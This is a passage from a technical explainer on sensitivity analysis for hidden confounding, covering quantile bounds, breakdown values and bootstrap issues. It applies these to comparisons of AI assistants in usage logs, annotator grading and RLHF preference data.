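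Masten and Poirier earlier derived sharp bounds on quantile effects under c-dependence, which limits differences in probability, for continuous or binary outcomes. If c is smaller than both p and 1 − p, putting the c-dependence limits into the general formula places the median of Y1 between the logged quantiles at levels 1/2 − c/(2p) and 1/2 + c/(2p). With c = 1/6 and p = 0.5, these levels are again one-third and two-thirds. With p = 0.2, they are 8% and 92%, compared with 28% and 72% under Tan's model at Λ = 2. At p = 0.1, the bounds on the median cover the whole scale.

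### Averaging before inverting

A log usually contains many groups of requests with different recorded characteristics. To bound a quantile across all the groups, Masten and colleagues calculate the limits on the distribution function within each group, average these limits over all requests, and only then convert shares into scores. Each group is weighted by its share of all requests, not its share of requests sent to the new model.

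The order matters because the overall share of requests below a given score is the weighted average of the groups' shares, which isn't generally true of quantiles. Suppose 90% of requests are routine, and the new model's severity scores on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 10% are risky, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. Without confounding, the overall 95% quantile is 5, since all routine requests and half of the risky ones score below that. But the groups' own 95% quantiles are 0.95 and 9.5, which have a weighted average of only 1.8.

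With Λ = 2 and half of each group going to the new model, the overall 95% quantile depends on the median score for risky requests, so it lies between 3.3 and 6.7. Bounding each group's 95% quantile and averaging the results would give a range from 1.77 to 1.84. This range looks very precise, but it bounds the average of the group quantiles, which is a different quantity, and it lies entirely below the correct range.

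Recorded characteristics can also narrow the bounds, as they do for averages. Suppose half of the requests are easy, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 4, and half are hard, with scores spread evenly from 4 to 8. If the log records difficulty, the overall median must be 4 for any Λ, because the easy requests fill exactly the bottom half of the distribution. If the log doesn't record difficulty and half of the requests went to the new model, the median could be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.3 at Λ = 2.

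Masten and colleagues present sharp bounds on quantile effects as new even for Tan's model, which is accurate for quantiles over the whole population. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, had already derived sharp bounds on the distribution function and its quantiles at fixed recorded characteristics. Their worst case switches at the same thresholds, Λ/(1 + Λ) and 1/(1 + Λ). They also showed how to bound the difference between two treatments at fixed characteristics, and how to average such bounds over characteristics.

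For means, that average is the effect on the whole population. For quantiles, it is the average of the quantile effects within groups, which can be very different from the quantile effect on the whole population, as the example of routine and risky requests shows. Masten and colleagues added bounds on the population-wide quantile effect, and they also bound the distribution of effects on individual requests. Unlike their paper, the earlier one covers treatments with many levels and effects that pass through an intermediate variable.

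Frauen and colleagues also describe how to compute their bounds from data. They train a neural network to estimate the distribution of outcomes given the recorded characteristics, then draw samples from it and reweight them. Masten and colleagues assume the distribution of the data is known and leave estimation and confidence intervals to future work, so anyone applying the population-wide bounds to a real log also has to allow for sampling error, which matters most in the tails.

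### Subtracting one model's range from the other's

An upper bound on the quantile treatment effect is the highest possible quantile of Y1 minus the lowest possible quantile of Y0. As with averages, this bound is sharp only if a single pattern of hidden selection can produce both extremes.

Suppose that higher scores mean more harm and that some requests are easy and others hard, but the log doesn't record which. Both models get low scores on easy requests, which tend to go to the new model, and high scores on hard requests, which tend to go to the old one. The logged scores then understate the new model's harm and overstate the old model's. With p = 0.5 and Λ = 2, this bias is as large as permitted if half of the requests are easy and the new model gets two-thirds of the easy requests and one-third of the hard ones. The true Y1 distribution is then at its most harmful limit and the true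 Y0 distribution is at its least harmful limit. If the two fractions are swapped, both distributions are at their opposite limits.

Masten and colleagues prove this in general for two versions of the assumption. The first version limits how much the choice of model can depend on Y1 and, separately, on Y0. Under this version, knowing one of the two distributions would not narrow the range for the other (Theorem 1). The second, stricter version limits how much the choice can depend on the two potential outcomes together. Frauen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to limiting the influence of hidden factors that account for all the remaining confounding, which is how the previous section defined q. Masten and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that every combination of extremes remains possible under the stricter version too, although the two outcomes may have to be related in a particular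 way, as they are when difficulty affects both.

Their Theorem 3 generalises this. If a quantity rises when Y1 moves towards higher scores and falls when Y0 does, its sharp bounds come from pairing the highest possible distribution of one with the lowest possible distribution of the other. Quantile effects have this property, so for any τ the sharp range runs from the lowest Y1 quantile minus the highest Y0 quantile to the highest Y1 quantile minus the lowest Y0 quantile. Some values inside the range may be impossible. For example, if people rate answers in whole numbers from 1 to 5, a quantile effect can be 1 or 2 but not 1.5.

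Qi and Xiong (2026) found in *The Missing Corner* that subtraction can fail to give sharp bounds when an analyst combines several sources of data on the same population. For example, a company might combine logs from a month when few users had the new assistant with logs from a month when most did, assuming that the requests were alike in both. The same set of potential outcomes must then be consistent with both logs, which can rule out a combination of extremes that each log would allow on its own.

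In one example, a quarter of units receive the treatment in one source and three-quarters in the other, with a limit of 2 on the odds in both. Subtracting the ranges gives an upper limit of +2.3 percentage points for the average effect, so the effect could be positive or negative. The true upper limit is −0.6 points, so the data show that the effect is negative.

Qi and Xiong confirm that the bounds for a single log can still be subtracted without losing precision. With several logs, subtraction can make the range too wide, but never too narrow. This happens only under the stricter version of the assumption, and only if the permitted probabilities of treatment differ between logs. They can differ even when the logs share the same Λ, because they also depend on p. The proofs cover averages of binary outcomes, so they don't establish how much precision a quantile comparison could lose.

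The practical loss from using subtraction may also be small. Qi and Xiong simulated 3,600 datasets with up to 30,000 observations per source. In half of them, the exact calculation would have revealed a negative effect given unlimited data. Neither that calculation nor subtraction detected one in any dataset, because sampling error made both ranges too wide.

Sometimes we only want to know whether the new model helped on the requests that people actually gave it. The log contains its scores on those requests, so only the scores that the old model would have got are uncertain. The factors a and b then become 1/Λ and Λ, whatever p is. With Λ = 2, the old model's median score on these requests would lie between the 25% and 75% quantiles of its logged scores. Masten and colleagues call the difference between the two models' quantiles on these requests the quantile treatment effect on the treated.

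### Pass or fail outcomes

Quantiles are of little use if each answer either passes or fails. Suppose we score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and the old model fails on 33% of requests and the new one on 18%. The 75% quantile then falls from 1 to 0, the largest change possible, while the 90% quantile stays at 1. The failure rate fully determines the distribution, so we can bound it directly.

If r is the failure rate in the new model's log, its failure rate over all requests lies between

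max{ar, 1 − b(1 − r)}  and  min{br, 1 − a(1 − r)}

These are the earlier limits, with failures replacing scores up to y. For the log of the two assistants at Λ = 1.5, they give the same range as before for the new assistant's success rate, 77.5% to 85%.

The other branch matters when failures are common or Λ is large. At Λ = 4, it limits the old assistant's failure rate to 58%, whereas br alone would allow up to 82.5%.

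Bounding a whole distribution therefore means bounding the failure rate for every threshold y that could define failure. If a severity score above 7 counts as a serious failure, setting y to 7 gives bounds on the rate of serious failures. A bound on this rate may be more useful than one on a quantile when a safety rule specifies a harmful outcome and a maximum acceptable rate.

### Quantile effects and effects on individual requests

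In the earlier example of five requests, the median of the individual differences Y1 − Y0 did not equal the quantile treatment effect at the median. To find the median difference, we have to know which Y1 belongs with which Y0.

Masten and colleagues separate these problems by describing the potential outcomes with a distribution for each outcome and a copula, which is a function that describes how the two outcomes go together, for example whether requests that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. Of the eleven quantities they consider, eight depend only on the separate distributions, including average and quantile effects. We can learn these exactly if there is no hidden confounding. The other three (the joint distribution of Y1 and Y0, the distribution of individual effects and its quantiles) also depend on the copula, which we can't learn from data in which each request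 went to only one model.

Even a perfect randomised experiment leaves this gap. Suppose it shows that both models' severity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The quantile treatment effect is then zero at every quantile. The two models might get the same score on every request, or the new model might be one point worse on 90% of requests and nine points better on the 10% where the old model scored above 9. Each model's overall distribution of scores would be the same in both cases.

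We can still bound the distribution of individual effects. If Y1 is at most y and Y0 is at least y − z, then Y1 − Y0 is at most z. When outcomes are continuous, at least F₁(y) − F₀(y − z) of requests meet both conditions. The sharp lower limit on the share of requests with an effect of z or less is the largest value of this difference over all y, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is 1 plus the smallest value of the difference, capped at 1. In the example, the largest difference at z = 1 is 10%, so the new model could be at least one point worse on up to 90% of requests.

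With pass or fail outcomes, the calculation needs only the two failure rates. If an experimenter had assigned requests to the two assistants at random and found failure rates of 18% for the new one and 33% for the old one, the new assistant would be better by 15 points. Those rates would be consistent with it making no outcomes worse and turning 15% of all requests from failures into passes. They would be equally consistent with it making 18% of requests worse and 33% better, which would happen if all its failures were on requests that the old assistant would have handled well.

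Hidden confounding adds to this uncertainty. Masten and colleagues treat the requests that went to each model separately, because the log records one of the two outcomes for each request. They insert the extreme distributions for the missing outcome and then allow any copula. At Λ = 1.5, the new assistant failed on 18% of its own requests and could have failed on up to 27% of the old one's. The share of requests that it made worse therefore lies between zero and 22.5%, compared with zero and 18% in the randomised experiment. These bounds are sharp if Λ applies to each potential outcome separately. Under the stricter version, which also restricts the joint distribution of Y1 and Y0, they remain valid but may be wider than necessary.

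## How much hidden selection would erase a reported improvement?

The bounds widen as Λ grows, so for any improvement in a log we can look for the breakdown value, the smallest Λ at which the range between them reaches zero. Hidden selection weaker than this can't account for the whole improvement, but stronger selection might.

### An invented usage log

Suppose a company's users choose between an old and a new assistant, and each assistant handles half of the sessions. Graders score every session for quality, with higher scores for better work. The new assistant's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The old assistant's scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and the same standard deviation, so the new one leads by 10 points at the mean and at every quantile. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented example has no recorded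 characteristics and enough sessions that we can ignore sampling error for now.

With equal use, each assistant's true median lies between its logged quantiles at levels 1/(1 + Λ) and Λ/(1 + Λ). In a normal distribution, these quantiles lie z standard deviations below and above the mean, where z is the standard normal quantile at level Λ/(1 + Λ). The new assistant's median could therefore be as low as 60 − 20z and the old one's as high as 50 + 20z, so the lowest possible effect is 10 − 40z. This is zero when z = 0.25, which corresponds to Λ/(1 + Λ) ≈ 0.599 and Λ ≈ 1.49.

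For the mean, Dorn and Guo's formula for normal outcomes gives a margin of 20 × φ × (Λ² − 1)/Λ, which reaches 10 points at Λ = 1.89.

To bound the 90% quantile, we use the fact that the true share of sessions above a given score is between a and b times the logged share. At Λ = 2.45, a is 0.70 and b is 1.73. The new assistant's 90% quantile could be as low as the score that 10%/a, or 14.2%, of its logged sessions exceed. The old assistant's could be as high as the score that 10%/b, or 5.8%, of its logged sessions exceed. Both scores are 81.4, so the breakdown value is 2.45. By symmetry, it is the same for the 10% quantile.

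| Effect on | Λ = 1.25 | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.4 to 15.6 | −0.1 to 20.1 | −7.2 to 27.2 | −17.0 to 37.0 | 1.49 |
| Mean | 6.4 to 13.6 | 3.6 to 16.4 | −0.9 to 20.9 | −6.9 to 26.9 | 1.89 |
| 10% or 90% quantile | 7.5 to 12.5 | 5.4 to 14.6 | 2.2 to 17.8 | −2.2 to 22.2 | 2.45 |

If the company is confident that Λ is no more than 1.5, it can conclude that the mean and both outer quantiles improved, but not quite that the median did. (Whether 1.5 is a plausible limit is a separate question.)

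Erasing the improvement takes more hidden selection at the outer quantiles than at the median, because their ranges of quantile levels are narrower. At Λ = 1.5, the range is 88% to 92% for the 90% quantile and 40% to 60% for the median. Scores are sparser in the tail, so each percentage point of sessions there covers about 2.3 times as many score points as it does near the median. But the range of levels is only a fifth as wide, so the range of scores is still less than half as wide.

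With heavier tails, the order can reverse. Suppose we measure minutes of work saved, and the share of the old assistant's sessions that save more than s minutes is 100/s² for any s above 10. The median is then 14 minutes, the 90% quantile is 32 and the 99% quantile is 100. If the new assistant again adds 10 minutes at every quantile, the breakdown value is 3.55 for the median and 1.85 for the 90% quantile.

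The order can also change if the two assistants' scores have different spreads. Suppose the new assistant's scores in the original log vary less, with a standard deviation of 15. It then leads by 16.4 points at the 10% quantile and by 3.6 at the 90% quantile. The breakdown values are 6.4 at the 10% quantile, 1.58 at the median and 1.43 at the 90% quantile. Hidden selection could easily explain the gain among the best sessions, but it would have to be very strong to explain the gain among the worst.

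### Good and bad marks

Suppose instead that users mark each session good or bad, and that the two assistants are again used equally. Users mark 60% of the new assistant's sessions good and 50% of the old one's, so the failure rates are 40% and 50%. With hidden selection, the new assistant's true failure rate could be as high as 0.4b and the old one's as low as 0.5a. Since b is Λ times a, these bounds are equal, at 45%, when Λ = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25.

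The breakdown value here is the old failure rate divided by the new one. This holds whatever share of sessions each assistant handled, unless failures are so common that the other branch of the bounds applies. In the first example, where the failure rates are 33% and 18%, the breakdown value is 1.83.

The size of a gain in percentage points is a poor guide to how robust it is. A 10-point gain has a breakdown value of 1.25 if failures fall from 50% to 40%, 2 if they fall from 20% to 10%, and 11 if they fall from 11% to 1%. Zhao and colleagues report a similar ratio from the smoking analysis by Cornfield and colleagues, in which a hidden trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the result.

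### Possible is not the same as likely

A zero effect becomes possible when Λ passes the breakdown value, but that doesn't make it likely. At Λ = 1.5, the effect on the median in the invented log could be anywhere from −0.1 to 20.1 points, and the bounds give no reason to think zero is more probable than 10 or 20. For the true effect to be zero, users would have to avoid the new assistant for sessions it would handle badly and choose the old assistant for sessions the old one would handle badly, to nearly the full extent that Λ permits. A hidden variable can also change the odds of using the new assistant by a factor of 1.5 without causing any bias. For example, people on phones may prefer the new assistant but bring the same kinds of requests as everyone else.

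*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) estimates the minimum strength of confounding that would make a zero average effect possible. It says that if this minimum is small, the effect "is likely to be zero", or at least that the conclusion is sensitive. Only the claim about sensitivity follows. To say how likely a zero effect is, we would need probabilities for how strong the hidden selection is and how closely it tracks quality, and the log contains neither.

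A breakdown value well above 1 doesn't prove that an improvement is real. It was 1.83 in the first example, where the new assistant was actually worse.

Analysts can also calculate breakdown values for conclusions other than "the effect is above zero". If switching assistants is worthwhile only for a median gain of at least 5 points, we solve 10 − 40z = 5, and the breakdown value falls from 1.49 to 1.22.

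### How sampling error lowers the breakdown value

A real log is a sample, so the lower bound is uncertain. Huang, Soriano and Pimentel (2023) separate the bias that hidden factors could cause from the error due to limited data in *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies*. To allow for both, an analyst raises the sensitivity limit until the confidence interval first includes zero. With more data, the limit at which this happens rises towards a value called the design sensitivity.

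The next table applies this to the invented log, giving the largest Λ at which we could still be 95% confident that the lowest possible effect is above zero. The calculation assumes that the sample shows exactly the 10-point gain, that sessions are independent and that p is known to be one half. It also uses a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest log.

| Sessions in total | Median | Mean | 90% quantile |
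|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.18 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 1.44 | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| Unlimited | 1.49 | 1.89 | 2.45 |

With 200 sessions, the 90% quantile loses almost all of its advantage over the median because so few scores lie in the tail. This problem is worse for more extreme quantiles. With unlimited data, the 99% quantile has a breakdown value of 3.9, but at that Λ, the old assistant's upper limit is the score that only 0.4% of its sessions exceed, or about two in 500.

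An analyst could look at all these values and then report whichever quantile seems most robust. Huang and colleagues warn that changing an analysis after seeing how sensitive it is may introduce bias. They recommend comparing designs in advance and, if a separate planning sample is available, using it to predict what the outcomes will look like.

### Estimating the bounds

Most logs record characteristics such as task type and prompt length, so an analyst has to estimate p and each assistant's score distribution given those characteristics. Masten, Poirier and Zhang (2020), in *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness*, do this for c-dependence, which limits the change in probability instead of the change in odds. They estimate p with a formula such as a logistic regression, fit quantile regressions for the outcomes, and insert both into the bounds. Because extreme quantiles are hard to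 estimate, they also replace quantile levels too close to 0 or 1 with fixed cut-offs, which are 5% and 95% in their application. The same cut-offs would work in the invented log for the 90% quantile at its breakdown value, where the upper limit is at the 94.2% level, just inside the cut-off, but not for the 99% quantile.

Tan developed bounds on average effects that give some protection against errors in the estimate of p. In large samples, these bounds are valid if either the formula for p or the formula for the average outcome is correct, even if the quantile regression is wrong.

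Zhao and colleagues compute confidence intervals with a percentile bootstrap, which needs only the worst case within each resample. In principle, we could instead compute a separate interval for every permitted pattern of hidden selection and take the lowest and highest ends, but the standard errors are too complicated for this to be practical. Zhao and colleagues prove that their interval is at least as wide as the combination of the separate bootstrap intervals, so in large samples it covers the whole range of possible averages with at least the intended probability. They recommend reporting it alongside the range without sampling error, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty more data could remove.

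### When the ordinary bootstrap fails

Resampling can give the wrong answer if the bounds switch from one formula to another exactly where the data lie, as they do for the median in the invented log. Its lower limit is the larger of two expressions, which are equal when p is exactly one half. Which one is larger in a resample depends on whether it has slightly more or slightly fewer sessions with the new assistant, and the two change with p at different rates. The sampling error therefore isn't normally distributed, and the ordinary bootstrap doesn't reproduce it correctly. With 1,000 sessions the discrepancy is small, less than a tenth of a point for each assistant's median, but it may be larger in other logs.

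Masten, Poirier and Zhang show that under c-dependence the bounds on the average effect can have this problem when a non-negligible share of the units has a p of exactly c or 1 − c. This can easily happen if all the recorded characteristics are categorical. Their alternative bootstrap estimates how the bounds respond to small changes in each direction and applies those responses to the resampled estimates.

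Their method covers average effects and quantile effects at fixed recorded characteristics. They leave quantile effects on the whole population to a separate paper, because an interval for even one quantile requires accurate estimates of the distribution function throughout the region around that quantile. Masten, Poirier and Ren expect standard methods to work for Tan's model but also leave the details open. An analyst can still apply a percentile bootstrap to these bounds, but neither paper proves that it covers the true range as often as it should. Simulations on artificial logs with a known answer would be a sensible check.

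### A job-training example

Masten, Poirier and Zhang apply their method to the National Supported Work programme, which gave participants a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months and regular meetings with a counsellor. In their experimental data, the programme randomly assigned 185 of 445 men to participate. Participation raised average earnings in 1978 by an estimated $1,633 (in 1982 dollars). They also make an observational comparison between 148 of the participants and 242 men from a national household survey, and find a gain of $3,337.

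| Data | Estimated gain | Breakdown value of c | 95% lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | $1,633 | 0.082 | 0.0156 |
| Observational | $3,337 | 0.037 | 0.009 |

The observational estimate is twice as large but less than half as robust. Sampling error also matters a great deal. In the experimental data, the estimated breakdown value allows hidden factors to change the probability of treatment by 8.2 percentage points, but the value that the data support with 95% confidence is only 1.6 points. For a man with an average chance of participating, this is roughly like a fall in Λ from 1.4 to 1.07. (A properly randomised experiment doesn't need this analysis, as the paper acknowledges, and the experimental data serve mainly as an illustration.)

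We get the confidence limit by plotting the confidence interval for the average effect against c and finding where its lower end first reaches zero. The same method works for Λ, because the bounds again only widen as Λ increases.

The same experiment supports a much more robust conclusion, that the programme cost more than it added to participants' earnings. It cost at least $7,865 per participant, while the estimated gain for those who took part was $1,738. According to the estimated bounds, no amount of hidden selection could make the gain exceed the cost. Even after allowing for sampling error, c would have to be about 0.5 for the gain to exceed the cost.

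### Repeated users, annotators and prompts

Both bootstrap methods assume independent observations. Sessions in a log are often not independent, since one person may contribute many of them and one annotator may grade hundreds. Suppose the 1,000 sessions in the invented log came from 100 users with ten sessions each, every user stayed with one assistant, and any two scores from the same user had a correlation of 0.2. The variance of each assistant's mean would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the log would be about as informative as 360 independent sessions. The largest Λ we could defend for the mean would fall from 1.65 to about 1.5.

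The usual remedy is to resample whole users instead of individual sessions and re-estimate everything in each resample. If the same annotators or prompts recur, the analyst can resample whole annotators or prompts. How much this changes the interval depends on the design. If every annotator grades both assistants equally often, a harsh annotator lowers both sets of scores and much of the error cancels. If both annotators and prompts recur, resampling only one of them leaves out the error from the other. With 20 annotators, there are only 20 units to resample, however many ratings they produced.

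*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) addresses the related problem of omitted variable bias in linear regression when whole groups receive the same treatment. Its results are for average effects, so an analyst can't apply them directly to quantile bounds.

Some logs also contain information that can narrow the intervals. For example, a company may have randomized which assistant appeared first in the menu. This order is an instrument if it influences which assistant people use and affects quality only through that choice. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines an instrument with Tan's limit on hidden confounding. In the paper's numerical experiments, adding the instrument made the confidence sets narrower. The bounds are for means and average effects.

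### Breakdown values across quantiles

Plotting the breakdown value for every quantile avoids having to choose a single quantile. Martínez-Iriarte (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Unconditional Quantile Effects*, introduces a curve of this kind, the quantile breakdown frontier, but for an effect other than the quantile treatment effect and with a different measure of selection. That effect is the change in the distribution of outcomes over a whole population if a policy moved some untreated people into treatment. The equivalent for the company would be to move another 10% of all sessions to the new assistant and see how overall quality changes.

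We don't know how the new assistant would score on the sessions that move, but we can predict it from the sessions it already handles, after matching on recorded characteristics. The paper uses c for the largest error in the predicted distribution function. If c is 0.2, the predicted share of moved sessions below any given score is wrong by at most 20 percentage points. The frontier at quantile τ is

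c(τ) = [τ − F_A(Q(τ) + g)] / δ

where δ is the share of sessions that move, Q(τ) is the current quantile over all sessions, g is the smallest improvement of interest, and F_A is the predicted distribution function over all sessions after the move. The numerator is the amount by which the predicted distribution function could be too low before the improvement fell below g. Dividing by δ converts this into an error for the moved sessions, the only ones with unknown scores. A negative frontier means that the improvement would be smaller than g even if the prediction were perfect, so there is no conclusion to test.

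Martínez-Iriarte applies this to 266,956 American men surveyed in 1983–85 and a policy that raises union membership from 26% to 36% by unionising the lowest-paid non-union workers. The 30% quantile of wages would rise by at least about 10% if c is at most 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.30). At the upper quantiles the frontier is negative. The ordinary bootstrap works for the frontier itself but fails if the analyst uses the value at one quantile to bound the effects at others, because those bounds again switch between formulas.

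For the invented log, suppose the company picks the 10% of sessions at random from those that the old assistant handles, and that any improvement counts. The frontier is then about 0.20 at the median and 0.14 at the 20% and 80% quantiles, so the median is the most robust, whereas under Tan's model it was the least. The order reverses because Λ limits proportional errors, which are small in absolute terms when few scores lie beyond a quantile, while Martínez-Iriarte's c allows the same absolute error at every quantile. Whether an improvement is more robust in the tails than in the middle therefore depends on how the analyst measures hidden selection as well as on the data.

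## Which AI comparisons contain hidden selection?

We can calculate a breakdown value for any two sets of results, even when hidden selection could not have affected them. Suppose a company flips a coin to decide which of two assistants answers each request, and finds failure rates of 20% and 18%. The breakdown value is 1.11, compared with 4 for a usage log with failure rates of 20% and 5%. With enough data, the coin-flip result is still the safer of the two, because no hidden factor can influence a coin. Before choosing a limit for Λ, we have to ask who or what decided which model each unit got.

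| Who decides | Unit | Treatment | Propensity score p | Possible hidden confounder | Does Λ have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user (usage log) | A request or session | The model the user picked | Estimated from the log | Difficulty, skill, taste | Yes, as a limit on how far hidden factors shift the user's odds |
| The date or the annotator pool | A request or a graded answer | The model in service then, or the model that pool graded | The new model's share of the combined data | A change in traffic, a stricter pool | Yes, as a limit on how much the periods or pools differ |
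| A random draw (routing, blind votes) | A session or vote | The model or pair drawn | Set by the designer | None in the draw | It equals 1, unless units later drop out or switch |
| Nobody (replay) | A stored prompt | Both models answer | Does not apply | None in the choice of model | No |

### Users, routers and dates

The bounds suit usage logs best. Sometimes the company's own software, called a router, picks the model instead of the user, for example by sending requests it classes as hard to the stronger model. The company can record everything the router took into account, which turns a hidden confounder into a measured one. But if the router follows a fixed rule, p is 0 or 1 for every kind of request, so the log contains no requests of the same kind that went to different models.

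In a before-and-after comparison, nobody chooses which model answers a request, because the old model answers every request before the launch and the new model answers every request after it. The applications of Λ above concern treatments people chose, such as union membership, but the algebra also works when the date determines the treatment. We combine the two periods and let p be the new model's share of requests with the same recorded characteristics. Those characteristics can't include the date, because p would then be 0 or 1. Λ limits how much more common any score could be in one period than in the other if the same model had answered throughout.

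Suppose hard requests fall from 40% of traffic to 20% in the month of the launch, and both models succeed on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. The success rate rises from 74% to 82%, although the new model is no better. If the two months have equally many requests, the odds that a request came after the launch are 1 to 2 for hard requests and 4 to 3 for easy ones. The correct Λ is therefore 2, which is above the 8-point rise's breakdown value of 1.44.

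The way people score answers may also change between the periods. If a new grading guide rules out scores that graders used before, no finite Λ is large enough, because Tan's assumption requires every score that is possible in one period to be possible in the other. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the public evaluation site began using an AI judge instead of rules to detect failed computer commands. It also changed the score formula, and many models' scores shifted. Arena recalculated the older scores with the new method, which is the right remedy. A model's score on the site can also move when neither the model nor the scoring has changed. Arena's ranking of AI agents compares each model with the average model, so a strong new competitor lowers every other model's score (Arena, 2026).

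### Annotators who grade different models

Many evaluations rely on paid annotators, who differ in strictness. Suppose lenient annotators approve 80% of answers and strict ones 50%, whichever model wrote them. Each model gets 1,000 gradings, but strict annotators happen to do a larger share of the old model's gradings than of the new model's.

| Model | Strict gradings | Approved | Lenient gradings | Approved | Overall |
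|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 250 | 125 | 750 | 600 | 72.5% |
| Old | 750 | 375 | 250 | 200 | 57.5% |

The new model leads by 15 points although the two models are equally good. An annotator's strictness affects both which model's answers they grade and the grades they give, so it is a confounder. The odds that a graded answer comes from the new model are 1 to 3 for strict annotators, 3 to 1 for lenient ones and 1 to 1 overall, so Λ is 3. The breakdown value of the lead is 1.55.

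This problem is easy to solve if the data include annotator identities and each annotator graded both models. The analyst then compares the models within each annotator's grades and finds no difference. Without identities, the annotators' strictness remains hidden and the bounds are useful.

If a company hires one pool of annotators for the old model and another for the new one, knowing the annotators' identities doesn't help, because p is 0 or 1 for every annotator. We can still apply Λ to the grades instead of the people. In the extreme case where the new model's pool is entirely lenient and the old model's entirely strict, the new model appears to lead by 80% to 50%. The strict pool would reject 50% of the new model's answers and the lenient pool rejects 20%. Rejections are 2.5 times as common in the strict pool, so Λ is 2.5 for each model's grades taken separately. This is also the breakdown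 value of the 30-point lead, as expected when the true difference is zero and the confounding is as harmful as Λ permits. The company could estimate this ratio by giving both pools the same few hundred answers to grade.

### Annotators who see both answers

Differences in annotators' strictness can't put one model ahead if every annotator grades both models' answers to the same prompt. But annotators can still disagree about which answer is better, or by how much, and the result then depends on which annotators do the grading.

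Suppose the new model writes more concisely. Annotators who like concise answers prefer it in 70% of comparisons, and annotators who like detail prefer it in 40%. The new model wins 55% of comparisons if the pool has equal numbers of each, but only 46% if four-fifths of the pool like detail. Both figures are correct averages for their pools. Taste is an effect modifier here, because it changes the size and even the direction of the difference but doesn't affect which models an annotator sees. Λ is the wrong tool because nothing hidden influenced that assignment. The remedy is to decide whose preferences matter and weight the annotators accordingly.

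Annotator strictness can also be an effect modifier. If an upgrade raises approval from 40% to 60% among strict annotators and from 95% to 97% among lenient ones, the average gain is 11 points in an evenly split pool and 3.8 points in a pool that is 90% lenient.

A side-by-side design also needs to randomise which model's answer appears on the left. If annotators pick the left-hand answer 53% of the time when two answers are equally good, a developer who always puts the new model on the left gives it a six-point lead over an equally good old model. Because each model always appears on the same side, no analysis of the results can separate the effect of position from the effect of the model.

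### Confounding in the preference data behind RLHF

In RLHF, people see both answers to a prompt, but their preference data can still be confounded, depending on what the developer wants to learn from them. The reward model trained on these data has to predict how people would react to prompts and answers they never saw, so it matters who saw which prompts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, define the treatment as a prompt with its two answers and the outcome as the choice between the answers. If companies assigned prompts to people at random, the choices would be unconfounded. But much preference data comes from users who write their own prompts, and users' aims influence both what they ask and which answer they prefer. In the paper's example, medical experts are more likely than other users to ask about niche topics and to prefer answers full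 of technical detail.

Suppose, in an invented example, that experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users 30%, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the specialist questions and 10% of the general ones, so the data show users choosing the technical answer for 75% of specialist questions and 35% of general ones. A reward model trained on these choices would learn that specialist questions call for jargon. But the type of question has no effect on anyone's preference, and a layperson with a specialist question would still choose the plain answer 70% of the time. If the developer had randomly assigned the questions to equal numbers of experts and others, users would have chosen the technical answer 55% of the time for both types. The user's expertise would then be an effect modifier rather than a confounder.

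Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this kind of confounding harms a reward model. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged one set of conversations for helpfulness and another, with very different prompts, for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels that score each set by the other criterion, so every pair of answers had both labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 examples each. In each set, half of the labels came from a simulated annotator who cares about helpfulness and half from one who cares about harmlessness. The sets differed in ρ, the share of examples in which the prompt type matched the annotator's aim. The aim is unrelated to the prompt type at ρ = 0.5 and always matches it at ρ = 1, as in the original dataset.

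We can translate ρ into Λ by treating the type of prompt as the treatment and the aim as the hidden factor. If both aims match their prompts equally often, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to Λ = 1.5, ρ = 0.8 to Λ = 4 and ρ = 0.9 to Λ = 9. No finite Λ is large enough when ρ = 1.

The table shows, for two of the reward models, the percentage of unseen pairs on which the model picked the answer labelled as preferred. Guessing would score 50%. The basic model received the annotator's aim as an extra input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each aim, and its training discouraged it from retaining features of the text that reveal the aim.

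| ρ in training | Basic, matching prompts | Adversarial, matching prompts | Basic, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 67.6 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

As the confounding grew, both models got worse on mismatched prompts, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness. The adversarial design helped at every level of confounding except the highest, where the training data contained no mismatched examples. Accuracy on matching prompts rose with the confounding, so a developer who checked a reward model only on held-out data from the same source would see better results from the most confounded training set than from the unconfounded one.

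The reward models were given each annotator's aim, which in this respect made their task easier than it would be with real data. They failed because they had few examples of unusual combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real preference data seldom include aims, and suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring their aims from past interactions. The labels for mismatched prompts were also synthetic, so the figures measure how reward models respond to confounding but not how much confounding real preference data contain.

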